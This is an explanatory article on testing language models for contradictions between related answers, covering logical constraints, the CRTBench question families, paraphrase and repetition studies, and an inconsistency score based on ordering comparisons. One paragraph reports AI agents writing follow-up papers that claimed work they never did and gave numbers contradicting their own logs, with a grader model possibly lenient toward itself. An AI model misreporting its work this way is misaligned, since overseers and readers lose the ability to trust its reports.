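# Testing language models for consistency between related answers

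## What does it mean for a model's answers to fit together?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. In a consistency test, researchers instead ask a model several related questions and compare its answers with one another to find any that cannot all be true. Researchers were running such tests on question-answering systems by 2019, and some recent ones draw on formal logic and fairly abstract mathematics.

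### How a benchmark scores answers

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good example of current practice. In UK AISI's *Tutorial*, each sample pairs an input with a target, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra". The model answers, a scorer grades the answer against the target, and the software can list the results with one row per sample. The target is commonly called the gold label. UK AISI defines the target as "the ideal answer or grading guidance", so it can be longer than one word. Where plain text matching would fail, a second model can grade the answer.

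The headline figure is an average over the rows. If question *i* earns the score *s*ᵢ, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a benchmark of *n* questions yields

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

NIST, the US standards agency, also notes in its *New Report* of February 2026 that evaluators often report a single number, the proportion of correct outputs. Calculating this proportion doesn't involve comparing the answers with each other.

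Average scores don't measure whether a model's answers fit together, even when the questions are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) deals with benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, such as one mathematics problem translated into many languages. Its correction adds a term (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) for each pair of questions in a group, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions and s̄ is the average score. This widens the error bar when the model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. On the translated problems, it nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The correction doesn't change the average, and because it uses only scores, it treats two wrong answers the same whether they agree or conflict.

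A small case makes the loss visible. Suppose three events happened in the order A, B, C, and a benchmark asks about each pair.

| | Gold label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, A or B? | A | A | B | B |
| Which came first, B or C? | B | B | B | C |
| Which came first, A or C? | A | C | A | C |
| Score | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Order that fits the answers | | none | B, A, C | C, B, A |

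Models 1 and 2 get the same score. Model 2 put one event in the wrong place, but Model 1 answered that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, which is impossible in any order of events.

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, objected to treating predictions in isolation. They argued that a model that answers "red" when asked the colour of a rose should lose marks for answering "no" when asked whether the rose is red. In one of their examples, a model correctly counted one bird in a photograph, but then answered that there was not one bird, that there were two birds, and that there were no birds.

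### Constraints and what they link

A constraint is a rule that links the answers to two or more questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, express it in a general form: if the questions x₁, …, xₙ satisfy a relation P, their true answers y₁, …, yₙ must satisfy a relation Q. A model *f* breaks the constraint if the questions satisfy P but its answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) don't satisfy Q. In the three-event example, P holds when the questions compare the same three events pair by pair, and Q holds when some order of the events fits all the answers. We can check whether the model's answers satisfy Q without knowing the true answers.

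The rule has to hold for the true answers, or a mistake in the test will look like a mistake by the model. For example, if A and C happened at the same moment, "which came first?" has no right answer and the constraint doesn't apply. Ribeiro and colleagues generated their constraints automatically, so they checked them on people. They showed crowd workers a question about a picture with its answer, hid the picture, and asked a second question whose answer should follow from the first. The workers answered 99% of these questions, and 97% of those answers were right. They answered only 13% of control questions about the same hidden pictures. The implications were therefore nearly always sound, though a few per cent of the "contradictions" in such a test may be due to faults in the questions.

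Answers have relational consistency when they can all be true together. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, turn that phrase into a procedure. They translate the shared premises into a logical formula φ and each answer into a formula ψᵢ, then join them all:

φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ.

A model's answers can be joined into one formula with the sign ∧, which means "and". The answers are consistent if some way the world could be makes the whole formula true, and a standard solver program can decide whether this is so. An answer of "unknown" adds nothing to the formula, so a model that replied "unknown" to everything would be consistent but useless.

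The simplest constraint is that two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, such as "Which came first, A or B?" and "Of A and B, which was earlier?" Another is that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, so a model that agrees that cats are mammals must deny that cats are not mammals.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, combine both kinds in what they call a question family, a set of differently worded questions whose answers logically determine one another. One of their families starts from the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Four other versions respectively restate the rule backwards (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining), put the question as a double negation, ask whether the ground is *not* wet, and use the passive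 voice. The answer should be "no" when the question is whether the ground is *not* wet, and "yes" in every other version. The bird questions are not a family in this strict sense, because a count of one bird implies that there are birds, but knowing that there are birds doesn't determine the count.

Three or more comparisons can be inconsistent even when any two of them are compatible, as with Model 1's three answers. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, look for inconsistencies of this kind in comparisons of dates and places, and in family trees. Their inconsistency score is roughly the share of comparisons that would have to change before the rest could all be true. They state the underlying rule using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how relations combine.

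A model's answer to a compound question should also agree with its answers to the question's parts. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, give the example of asking how long the best film of 2022 runs. If the model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best film, then its answer to the compound question should match its answer about that film's length. This constraint applies whether or not that film was the best, because it only requires the model to be consistent with its own choice.

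When the answers are probabilities, they must obey the laws of probability. In a football example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. Because the answers are numbers, we can also measure how inconsistent they are. A group-stage forecast of 49% would be only slightly too low, while 10% would be a serious inconsistency.

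### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

Accuracy is agreement with the gold labels. If the labels can all be true together, a model that gets every question right is also consistent. But a consistent model can be inaccurate, like Model 3 in the table, which is perfectly consistent and scores zero. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, also distinguishes logical consistency, which concerns contradictions with oneself or with given constraints, from agreement with single facts in a knowledge base. Some consistency measures also depend on accuracy. Gu and Chen's family score is a strict form of accuracy, because it counts a family as consistent only if all five answers match their labels. A model that replied "Cannot be determined" to all five versions of the rain question would fail, even though its answers agree with each other.

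Repeatability is whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same prompt. Model 1 might answer every time that C came before A, and its contradiction would then be repeatable. NIST treats variation on the same question as a separate component of a benchmark result. In its example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about small tables and judgements of whether an argument is valid, but results on the individual table questions varied less. In *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the field, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) also separate tests that vary the input from tests that repeat the same input. They caution that repeating it at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, can exaggerate inconsistency.

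The two properties interact. A model that guessed at random on the three events would give one of eight sets of answers, two of which are loops. It would contradict itself a quarter of the time by chance, which is a good reason to repeat the questions before concluding much from a single loop.

Majority-vote self-consistency aims to improve a model's answers by having it work through one question several times and taking the most common result. Salla and colleagues, who credit the method to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, point out that the voting happens separately for each question, so the winning answers can still conflict. Voting can even create a conflict that none of the individual runs contained. Suppose a model answers all three questions about the events in three separate runs, and the runs imply the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each order is possible, but A precedes B in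 two of the three runs, B precedes C in two, and C precedes A in two, so the vote produces Model 1's loop. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. Salla and colleagues suggest a variant that first discards any sampled answer that conflicts with the answers already accepted, then takes the vote.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence should be right. Measuring calibration requires gold labels or waiting for the events to happen. A calibrated model can still break the laws of probability. Suppose it makes five forecasts at 60% confidence, including "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow". Exactly one of those two will come true. If two of the other three also come true, the model is right three times out of five, which matches its confidence. But it has assigned a total of 120% to two outcomes whose probabilities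 must add up to 100%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) examines both calibration and consistency, estimating consistency across five wordings of each fact, along the lines of "X was authored by Y" and "Y wrote X".

Papers use "self-consistency" in different ways, which makes the topic harder to follow. Lin and colleagues use it for the absence of contradictions, and add in a footnote that earlier papers define it differently. Chen and colleagues begin from the same idea, but their formal definition requires equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. Salla and colleagues use the word for the voting technique, and Fluri and colleagues call a model "self-inconsistent" when it gives conflicting outputs on repeated calls with the same input. Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency in the literature, and report that some definitions contradict each other.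 A reader can usually tell which meaning applies by checking whether the wording, the question, or only the random draw changed between answers.

### Why look for contradictions

One reason to test for consistency is that a contradiction exposes an error without a gold label. Even if Model 1 had been answering questions about events whose dates nobody knows, its three answers would still contradict each other, so at least one would have to be wrong. Fluri and colleagues build their method on this, intending it for tasks where people cannot supply the right answer. However, the loop is not enough to tell which of the three answers is false. A measure like Gu and Chen's loses the advantage of working without labels, because it needs one for every version of a question.

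Lin and colleagues give another reason to care about consistency: a model that contradicts itself cannot provide a stable explanation. Model 1, for example, has placed another event before each of the three, so whichever event it names as the first will conflict with one of its earlier answers. A user looking for the model's reasons for naming A would find support in the first comparison and equally good reasons against A in the third.

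Lin and colleagues describe this as a matter of the model's internal reasoning, which a test of its answers cannot establish. A model may produce a loop because it stores conflicting information about the events, misread one question, or sampled an unlikely word. Novikova and colleagues review only behavioural consistency, meaning what a model does across related inputs, and the tests provide evidence about this behaviour.

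## Why does a high score on separate questions not rule out contradictions?

An average score shows how many errors a model made, but not which questions it got wrong. Suppose two models each answer 500 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 100 families of five, and each gets 90% right.

| | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
| Where they fall | all five answers in 10 families | one answer in each of 50 families |
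| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Families with all five right | 90 | 50 |
| Families with a contradiction | 0 | 50 |

A model that makes consistent errors can get the same benchmark score as one that contradicts itself. Model 4 is wrong about ten things, however the question is worded. Model 5 has the same score but contradicts itself in half of the families of related questions.

These two cases are the extremes. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, and each family has *k* questions, then the share of families with no error, *F*, must lie in the range

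1 − k(1 − a) ≤ F ≤ a.

*F* is highest when the errors fill whole families and lowest when each error lands in a different family. If the errors are independent, *F* is aᵏ. For a model that gets each of five wordings right 98.9% of the time, independent errors give an *F* of 0.989⁵, or 94.6%, and the lowest possible *F* is 94.5%. A score of 98.9% would therefore allow few contradictions if it held for every wording.

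### Five versions of each question

A model may answer one version of a question correctly but get other versions wrong. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 98.9% of their original questions right but answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of question families, give or take about five points.

The CRTBench benchmark has 1,750 questions in 350 families. It covers seven kinds of reasoning, with 50 families for each: simple if-then arguments, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "at least one is not"), quantifiers such as "all" and "some", chains of several inferences, nested negations, and conditional fallacies, such as concluding that a mammal must be a dog because all dogs are mammals.

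Each family has a base question and four rewordings. Every family includes a double negation and a "negation flip", which normally reverses the right answer. Most also include a passive-voice version (300 families) and a contrapositive (290), which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". The remaining rewordings apply De Morgan's laws (50) or restate a quantifier (60). The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026 and set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it.

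| Model | Base question right (%) | All five right (%) | Contra-positive (%) | Double negation (%) | Negation flip (%) | Passive voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
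| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

An appendix describes the last four columns as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewording right. That can't be correct for every model. o4-mini got 98.6% of base questions right, and every family has a negation flip, so it couldn't have got both the base question and the negation flip right in 99.1% of families. The numbers make sense if they measure how often the two answers were consistent, including cases where both were wrong.

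On that reading, GPT-5.4-mini got roughly 90% of all 1,750 questions right. If errors at that rate were independent, about 60% of families would have none, which is close to what Gu and Chen found. So most of the gap between 98.9% and 60.3% comes from rewordings that were harder than the base questions, and from each family having five questions the model could get wrong.

The contradictions are still real. GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families but got only four base questions wrong. So in at least 135 families, it answered the base question correctly but at least one rewording incorrectly. Gu and Chen's strict scoring also fails a family whose five answers agree but are wrong, which can account for at most four of the failures.

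Extra reasoning had mixed effects. When Gu and Chen set reasoning effort to high, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. With high reasoning, it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions. That answer contradicts a "yes" elsewhere in the same family of questions if it means that the premises don't settle the question, but not if it is a refusal to answer. Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 points and didn't change GPT-5.4's. The best result, 96.9%, came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for reasoning.

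### Are the rewordings equivalent?

Gu and Chen checked the families by hand, but they didn't measure whether independent reviewers agreed, and some of their published examples contain questions that aren't strictly equivalent. One family asks whether an animal that is a mammal is necessarily a dog. Its negation flip asks whether we can rule out that the animal is a dog. The right answer to both is "no", but neither answer follows from the other. If we knew the animal was a cat, the first answer would still be "no" and the second would be "yes". A model could therefore get one of these questions wrong without contradicting itself.

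An if-then rule and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, but the contrapositive can require a harder inference. If a model is told that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, it can conclude in one step that the ground is wet. If it is told instead that dry ground means no rain, and that it is raining, it has to reason backwards that the ground can't be dry, because then it would not be raining. A model that gets the first version right and the second wrong has contradicted itself, but the cause may be weak logic rather than sensitivity to wording.

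Negative questions are also ambiguous in ordinary English. "Is it not the case that the ground is wet?" can be a literal question about whether the ground is dry or a rhetorical suggestion that it is wet. "Yes" means the ground is dry in the first reading and wet in the second. CRTBench prints NOT in capitals in its double negations, which favours the literal reading but may not rule out the rhetorical one.

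*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower on questions of the form "does it not follow" than on other negated forms. Three of the stronger models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, dropped by 60 points or more. The phrase's ambiguity might explain this. People often use "does it not follow?" to suggest that it does follow, so a model that took the phrase that way would lose marks even if its logic was sound.

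### What a contradiction proves

If the rewordings are equivalent, a contradiction between the model's answers shows that at least one of them is false, even if we don't know the true answers. True answers satisfy the constraint that links the questions, so answers that violate it can't all be true. This assumes that the questions have true answers and that we have interpreted the model's replies correctly.

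For yes-or-no questions, we can also put limits on the model's accuracy. When a model gives conflicting answers to two wordings of one question, exactly one of the answers is wrong. If it does this for a share *d* of the questions, and gets both wordings wrong for a share *w*, then its accuracy over all the answers is

1 − d/2 − w.

If a model contradicts itself on 20% of questions, its accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. One answer in each conflicting pair is right and the other is wrong, so half of that 20% counts as correct and half as incorrect. Without gold labels, we can't tell where in that range the accuracy lies, because we don't know how many of the model's consistent answers are wrong.

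Software testers have used this kind of argument since the 1990s. They often can't say in advance what a program should output, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a report that dates from 1998, proposed generating new tests from the inputs and outputs of tests that a program had apparently passed. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 142.8 degrees, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a fault. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the original input the "source test case", the altered one the "follow-up test case", and the rule that links the inputs and outputs a "metamorphic relation". In CRTBench, the base question is the source and the rewordings are the follow-ups. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes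 MetaQA, which applies metamorphic relations to language models to look for made-up claims without using outside knowledge.

Language researchers arrived at similar tests. The short history in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Gan and Ng with showing in 2019 that question-answering systems lost accuracy on paraphrased questions. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual queries. Sclar and colleagues later found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 points.

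Faghih and colleagues then tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

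Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but individual answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across wordings. But the majority answer was graded differently from the original answer on 13.9% of the questions, and the grade varied across wordings on 29.7%. A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, showed no change in accuracy on another factual set, although the grade differed on 23.1% of the questions.

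These figures only approximate the number of contradictions. Answers to the factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so two different wrong dates would count as agreement, and a change from a wrong answer to a refusal would count as disagreement. The figures do show that Gu and Chen's near-perfect results for the passive voice don't extend to every change of wording. Turning a short logic question into the passive is a much smaller change than freely paraphrasing a factual question.

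Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording with the share it answered correctly in at least one. Ordinary accuracy fell between the two. In some cases, models missed the original wording of another 30% of questions but got at least one other wording right. They interpret this as knowledge that the models have but don't reliably retrieve. Some of these extra correct answers are probably luck, because a model that guesses is more likely to be right at least once in several attempts than in one.

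*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between answering both versions of a problem correctly and giving both the same answer, which may be wrong. In one test, adding irrelevant statements to the problems changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely moved even though nearly 30% of the answers had changed. Completely rewriting the premises, rather than just shuffling them, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points and its agreement by a further 9.7 points.

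### Separating contradictions from random variation

A model may also disagree with itself when nothing has changed. Suppose we ask the same yes-or-no question twice, and each answer is independently 95% likely to be right. The answers disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

With five answers, the chance of at least one disagreement rises to 22.6%. If we reworded the question and found the same rates, we would have no evidence that the wording mattered.

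We can't work out the amount of random disagreement from accuracy alone. A model with 95% accuracy might get the same 95% of the questions right every time and the other 5% wrong every time, and so never disagree with itself. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question *i*, the expected disagreement is the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the questions. For an average accuracy of 95%, this can be anything from zero to 9.5%, so researchers have to ask each question more than once to measure it.

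Gu and Chen reported no such repetitions, but random variation can't explain their largest effect. GPT-5.4-mini got only 1.1% of the base questions wrong, so if every wording had been equally easy, chance would have produced disagreement in at most about 2% of pairs. The answers to the base question and its contrapositive disagreed in 27.6% of pairs. Smaller effects, such as the 1.3% disagreement for the passive voice, could be due to chance, so they would need to be compared with plain repetition.

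*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares the effects of repeating and rewording a request to models that look at a series of images and score progress on an instructed task. The researchers sent the identical request ten times for each of 300 pairs of image sequence and instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across the repeated calls and 0.52, nearly six times as much, across paraphrases of the instruction.

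Repeating the same question is not always a sufficient baseline for judging the effect of an edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They also tested smaller models on medical triage, using 24 combinations of edit, task and model. The effect of the edit exceeded random variation in 14 combinations, but 12 of those effects were no longer significant when compared with an ordinary paraphrase.

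The size of an edit also affects how often answers change. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text changed by a harmless paraphrase from 5% to 60%, one model's rate of changed answers on a triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Edit size could therefore explain part of the failures that Gu and Chen attribute to logical operations rather than surface changes. Their passive-voice version of the rain question adds one word to the final question, while the contrapositive leaves that question unchanged and rewrites the rule. An ordinary paraphrase of the rule that changes as many words would be a better control. The 27.6% disagreement is large enough that it would probably remain with that control, but some of the smaller differences might not.

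*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses a matched paraphrase as its baseline. For Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the mismatch between answers about a statement and its opposite was larger than the change in answers when the statement was paraphrased. Difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain this, because expressing the opposite with an explicit negation made the mismatch larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma.

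*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on the strongest models of late 2026, though it tested whether papers agree with the work behind them, not whether reworded questions get the same answer. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and an automated grader compared the new papers with the agents' code and logs. Of the 135 new papers, 114 failed this integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have been lenient with its own work.

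### Questions without a right answer

Personality questionnaires are useful for testing consistency because they have no gold labels. A language model that rates itself as both trusting and distrustful of people has given inconsistent answers, even though nobody can check whether it really trusts them. The contradiction undermines any description of the model as trusting or distrustful, but it doesn't prove a factual error, since there may be no fact to be wrong about.

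*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave a 120-item questionnaire to seven models from 2022 to 2024. For each statement, such as "You worry about things", the model chose one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The paper examined 38 pairs of similar statements, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 opposed pairs, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on similar statements but less consistent on opposed ones.

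A tendency to agree with everything would produce this pattern. A model that answered "very accurate" to every statement would pass all the similar pairs and fail all the opposed ones, so passing the similar pairs alone is weak evidence of a coherent personality.

It is also unclear whether Sandhan and colleagues used raw or reversed scores to test opposed pairs, because their description of the test mentions only "response scores". They normally reverse the scale for negatively worded items, so a trusting respondent scores high both for accepting "You trust what people say" and for rejecting "You distrust people". But they count an opposed pair as consistent only if its two scores point in opposite directions. This rule works for raw scores and would penalise a coherent respondent if applied to reversed ones.

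They measured plain repetition by running the unchanged questionnaire three times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave identical answers to every item in all three runs, but when they paraphrased the items, it gave the same answer throughout to only 28.3% of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash's consistency fell from 100% to 57.5%. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in every run to only 84.2% of items even without rewording, so part of its drop to 54.2% may be random variation. This also shows that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers.

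Most of the models became more consistent when they answered all the items in one conversation and could see their earlier replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement across paraphrases rose from 28.3% to 65%. To test how much the models relied on those replies, Sandhan and colleagues changed every earlier answer in the conversation to the neutral option, which the models had rarely chosen. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then switched completely to the neutral option, while the two GPT models chose it for about 30 to 35 of the 120 items. Agreement within a single conversation may therefore come from copying earlier answers, which a tester can prevent by asking each question in a new conversation.

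## How can contradictions among comparisons be counted?

Counting loops is a poor way to measure how badly a model contradicts itself, because one mistake can create many loops. If a model orders every pair among 20 events correctly except that it puts the last event before the first, that mistake creates 18 loops of three events and more than 260,000 loops in all. Lin and colleagues instead base their inconsistency score on the smallest number of answers that would have to change before all the answers could be true together.

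### Drawing the answers as arrows

Lin and colleagues ask about every ordered pair of items. For events, the model has to say whether A came before or after B, and separately whether B came before or after A. N events require N(N − 1) questions, or 380 for 20 events. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, so a model that answers both "A is before B" and "B is after A" produces two arrows from A to B. Places need two diagrams, one for east-west and one for north-south, because an answer like "northeast" specifies a position in both.

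If some order fits all the answers, we can line up the events so that every arrow points forward, and then no path along the arrows can return to its start. Conversely, if there are no loops, we can start at any event and follow the arrows backwards until we reach an event that no arrow points to. We put that event first, remove it, and repeat until we have a complete order. The answers are therefore consistent exactly when the drawing has no loop. The shortest loop has two events, with one arrow from A to B and another from B to A.

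A quick way to check for loops is to count the arrows pointing at each event, a number called its in-degree. *The Power of the Score Sequence of a Tournament* (Ghosh, Kuchlous and colleagues, 2026) describes the check for a tournament, a drawing with exactly one arrow between each pair of items. A tournament of n items has no loops exactly when its in-degrees are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. With two answers per pair, the in-degrees must be 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2(n − 1).

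Suppose three events happened in the order A, B, C. Model 1 from the first example put A before B, B before C, and C before A. It gives the same orderings when we swap the two events in each question. Model 6 always answers "before".

| Question | Model 1 | Arrow | Model 6 | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A before or after B? | before | A → B | before | A → B |
| Is B before or after A? | after | A → B | before | B → A |
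| Is B before or after C? | before | B → C | before | B → C |
| Is C before or after B? | after | B → C | before | C → B |
| Is A before or after C? | after | C → A | before | A → C |
| Is C before or after A? | before | C → A | before | C → A |
| Wrong answers | 2 | | 3 | |
| Fewest changes | 2 | | 3 | |
| Inconsistency score | 2/3 = 67% | | 3/3 = 100% | |

Model 1 needs two changes, one to each of its answers about the same pair. Model 6 contradicts itself on all three pairs, and each pair needs one change. It gets the worst possible score even though half of its answers are right.

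### The formula

Lin and colleagues define the score as

I(A; C) = min |A \ B| / |M|.

M is the set of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and A is the set of the model's answers. C is the trusted context, meaning any relations we take as given. B can be any set of relations that includes C and contains no contradictions. A \ B is the set of answers not in B, and the minimum is reached by the B that leaves out the fewest answers.

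They use two special cases in their experiments. With no trusted context, they put the items in an order, count the arrows that point backwards, and calculate

I = (backward arrows) / (N(N − 1)/2).

If the trusted context settles the whole order, only one B is possible and the score is the ordinary error rate:

I = (wrong answers) / (N(N − 1)).

In the first case, the count is at most half of N(N − 1). Any arrow that points backwards in one order points forwards in the reverse order, so the two orders have N(N − 1) backward arrows in total, and the better order has at most half of them. Dividing the count by this maximum gives a scale from 0 to 100%.

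However, the general formula divides by N(N − 1) with or without trusted context, so the first special case doesn't follow from it. Two of Model 1's six answers have to change, which gives 33% by the general formula and 67% by the special case. If we then supply the true order A, B, C as trusted context, the same two answers have to change, but the score drops from 67% to 33%. A score without context therefore has to be halved before it can be compared with a score measured against a known order.

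The score also combines two kinds of contradiction. Let d be the number of pairs on which the model's two answers conflict. Each of these pairs costs exactly one change in any order. Every other pair has two matching arrows, which cost either nothing or two changes. If m is the smallest number of these pairs that must be turned round to remove the remaining loops, then

fewest changes = d + 2m.

For Model 1, d is 0 and m is 1. For Model 6, d is 3 and m is 0. A model can score 100% only if it contradicts itself on every pair, as Model 6 does, so a very high score suggests a habit such as always answering "before" more than confusion about the order. Lin and colleagues did find a preference for one answer when they read individual responses, but their score doesn't distinguish that preference from longer loops unless they also publish d.

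### What the exact score implies about errors

Suppose e of the model's answers are wrong. Changing those e answers would produce the true order, which is consistent, so the fewest changes needed, k, can't be more than e. The score is k divided by N(N − 1)/2, and the error rate is e divided by N(N − 1). It follows that

error rate ≥ score / 2.

The error rate also has an upper limit, 1 − score/2. Changing all the right answers would produce the true order in reverse, which is consistent too, so k can't be more than the number of right answers.

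Model 1's error rate must therefore be between 33% and 67%. It is 33% if the events happened in the order A, B, C, and 67% if they happened in the order C, B, A. Model 6's error rate must be exactly 50%, whatever the true order. A score of zero does not limit the error rate, since Model 3 in the first example got every comparison backwards without contradicting itself. These limits assume that no two events happened at the same time and that the model answered every question.

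Some errors are also more likely than others to show up as contradictions. If a model consistently swaps two events that are next to each other in the true order, it gets two answers wrong but creates no loop. If it swaps the first and last of 20 events, it also gets two answers wrong, but this creates loops and raises the score to 2/190, or 1.1%.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Mathematicians call this the feedback arc set problem. An arc is an arrow, and a feedback arc set is a set of arrows that includes at least one from every loop. Twenty events have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so checking them one by one isn't practical. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found a fast method for any of those problems.

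Lin and colleagues cite a 1972 proof by Richard Karp that translates another hard problem into this one. The other problem can be pictured as a city putting cameras on as few street corners as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. Karp represents each corner as an arrow. For each street, he adds two more arrows, from the tip of each corner's arrow to the tail of the other's, so that every street forms a loop through its two corners. Removing a corner's arrow breaks the loops of all the streets that meet there, just as a camera on that corner would cover those streets. Removing a street's arrow is never better, because any loop that uses it must also use the next corner's arrow. The smallest set of arrows that breaks every loop therefore gives the smallest set of cameras.

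That drawing has no arrow between most pairs, whereas Lin and colleagues ask about every pair. Finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard for tournaments, according to *Dominant tournament families* (2020), but approximating it is easier. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that the tournament problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme. This means that for any margin we choose, such as 1%, a method exists that gets within that margin of the minimum, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items. The power can be very large for a small margin.

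NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the number of items, and an exact answer is still practical for 20. We can find the best order for small sets first and use those to solve larger ones. For each set, we try each member in last place, put the others in the best order already found for them, count the arrows that point backwards, and keep the order with the fewest. Twenty items have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, which an ordinary computer can handle. Most of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used had 20 items, so they could have calculated exact scores for those. Their set of 51 US states has about 2 × 10¹⁵ subsets, too many for this method.

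### Sorting by in-degree

Lin and colleagues instead sort the items by in-degree, the number of arrows pointing at each item, from lowest to highest, and count the arrows that point backwards. Their full procedure first divides the drawing into groups in which every item can be reached from every other by following arrows. When every pair has two answers, sorting by in-degree already puts those groups in the right order.

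The paper proves that removing the arrows that point backward in its order always leaves a graph with no loops. This is true of any order, including a random one, and the proof doesn't show that the method removes as few arrows as possible. The paper says so and describes its reported score as an upper bound.

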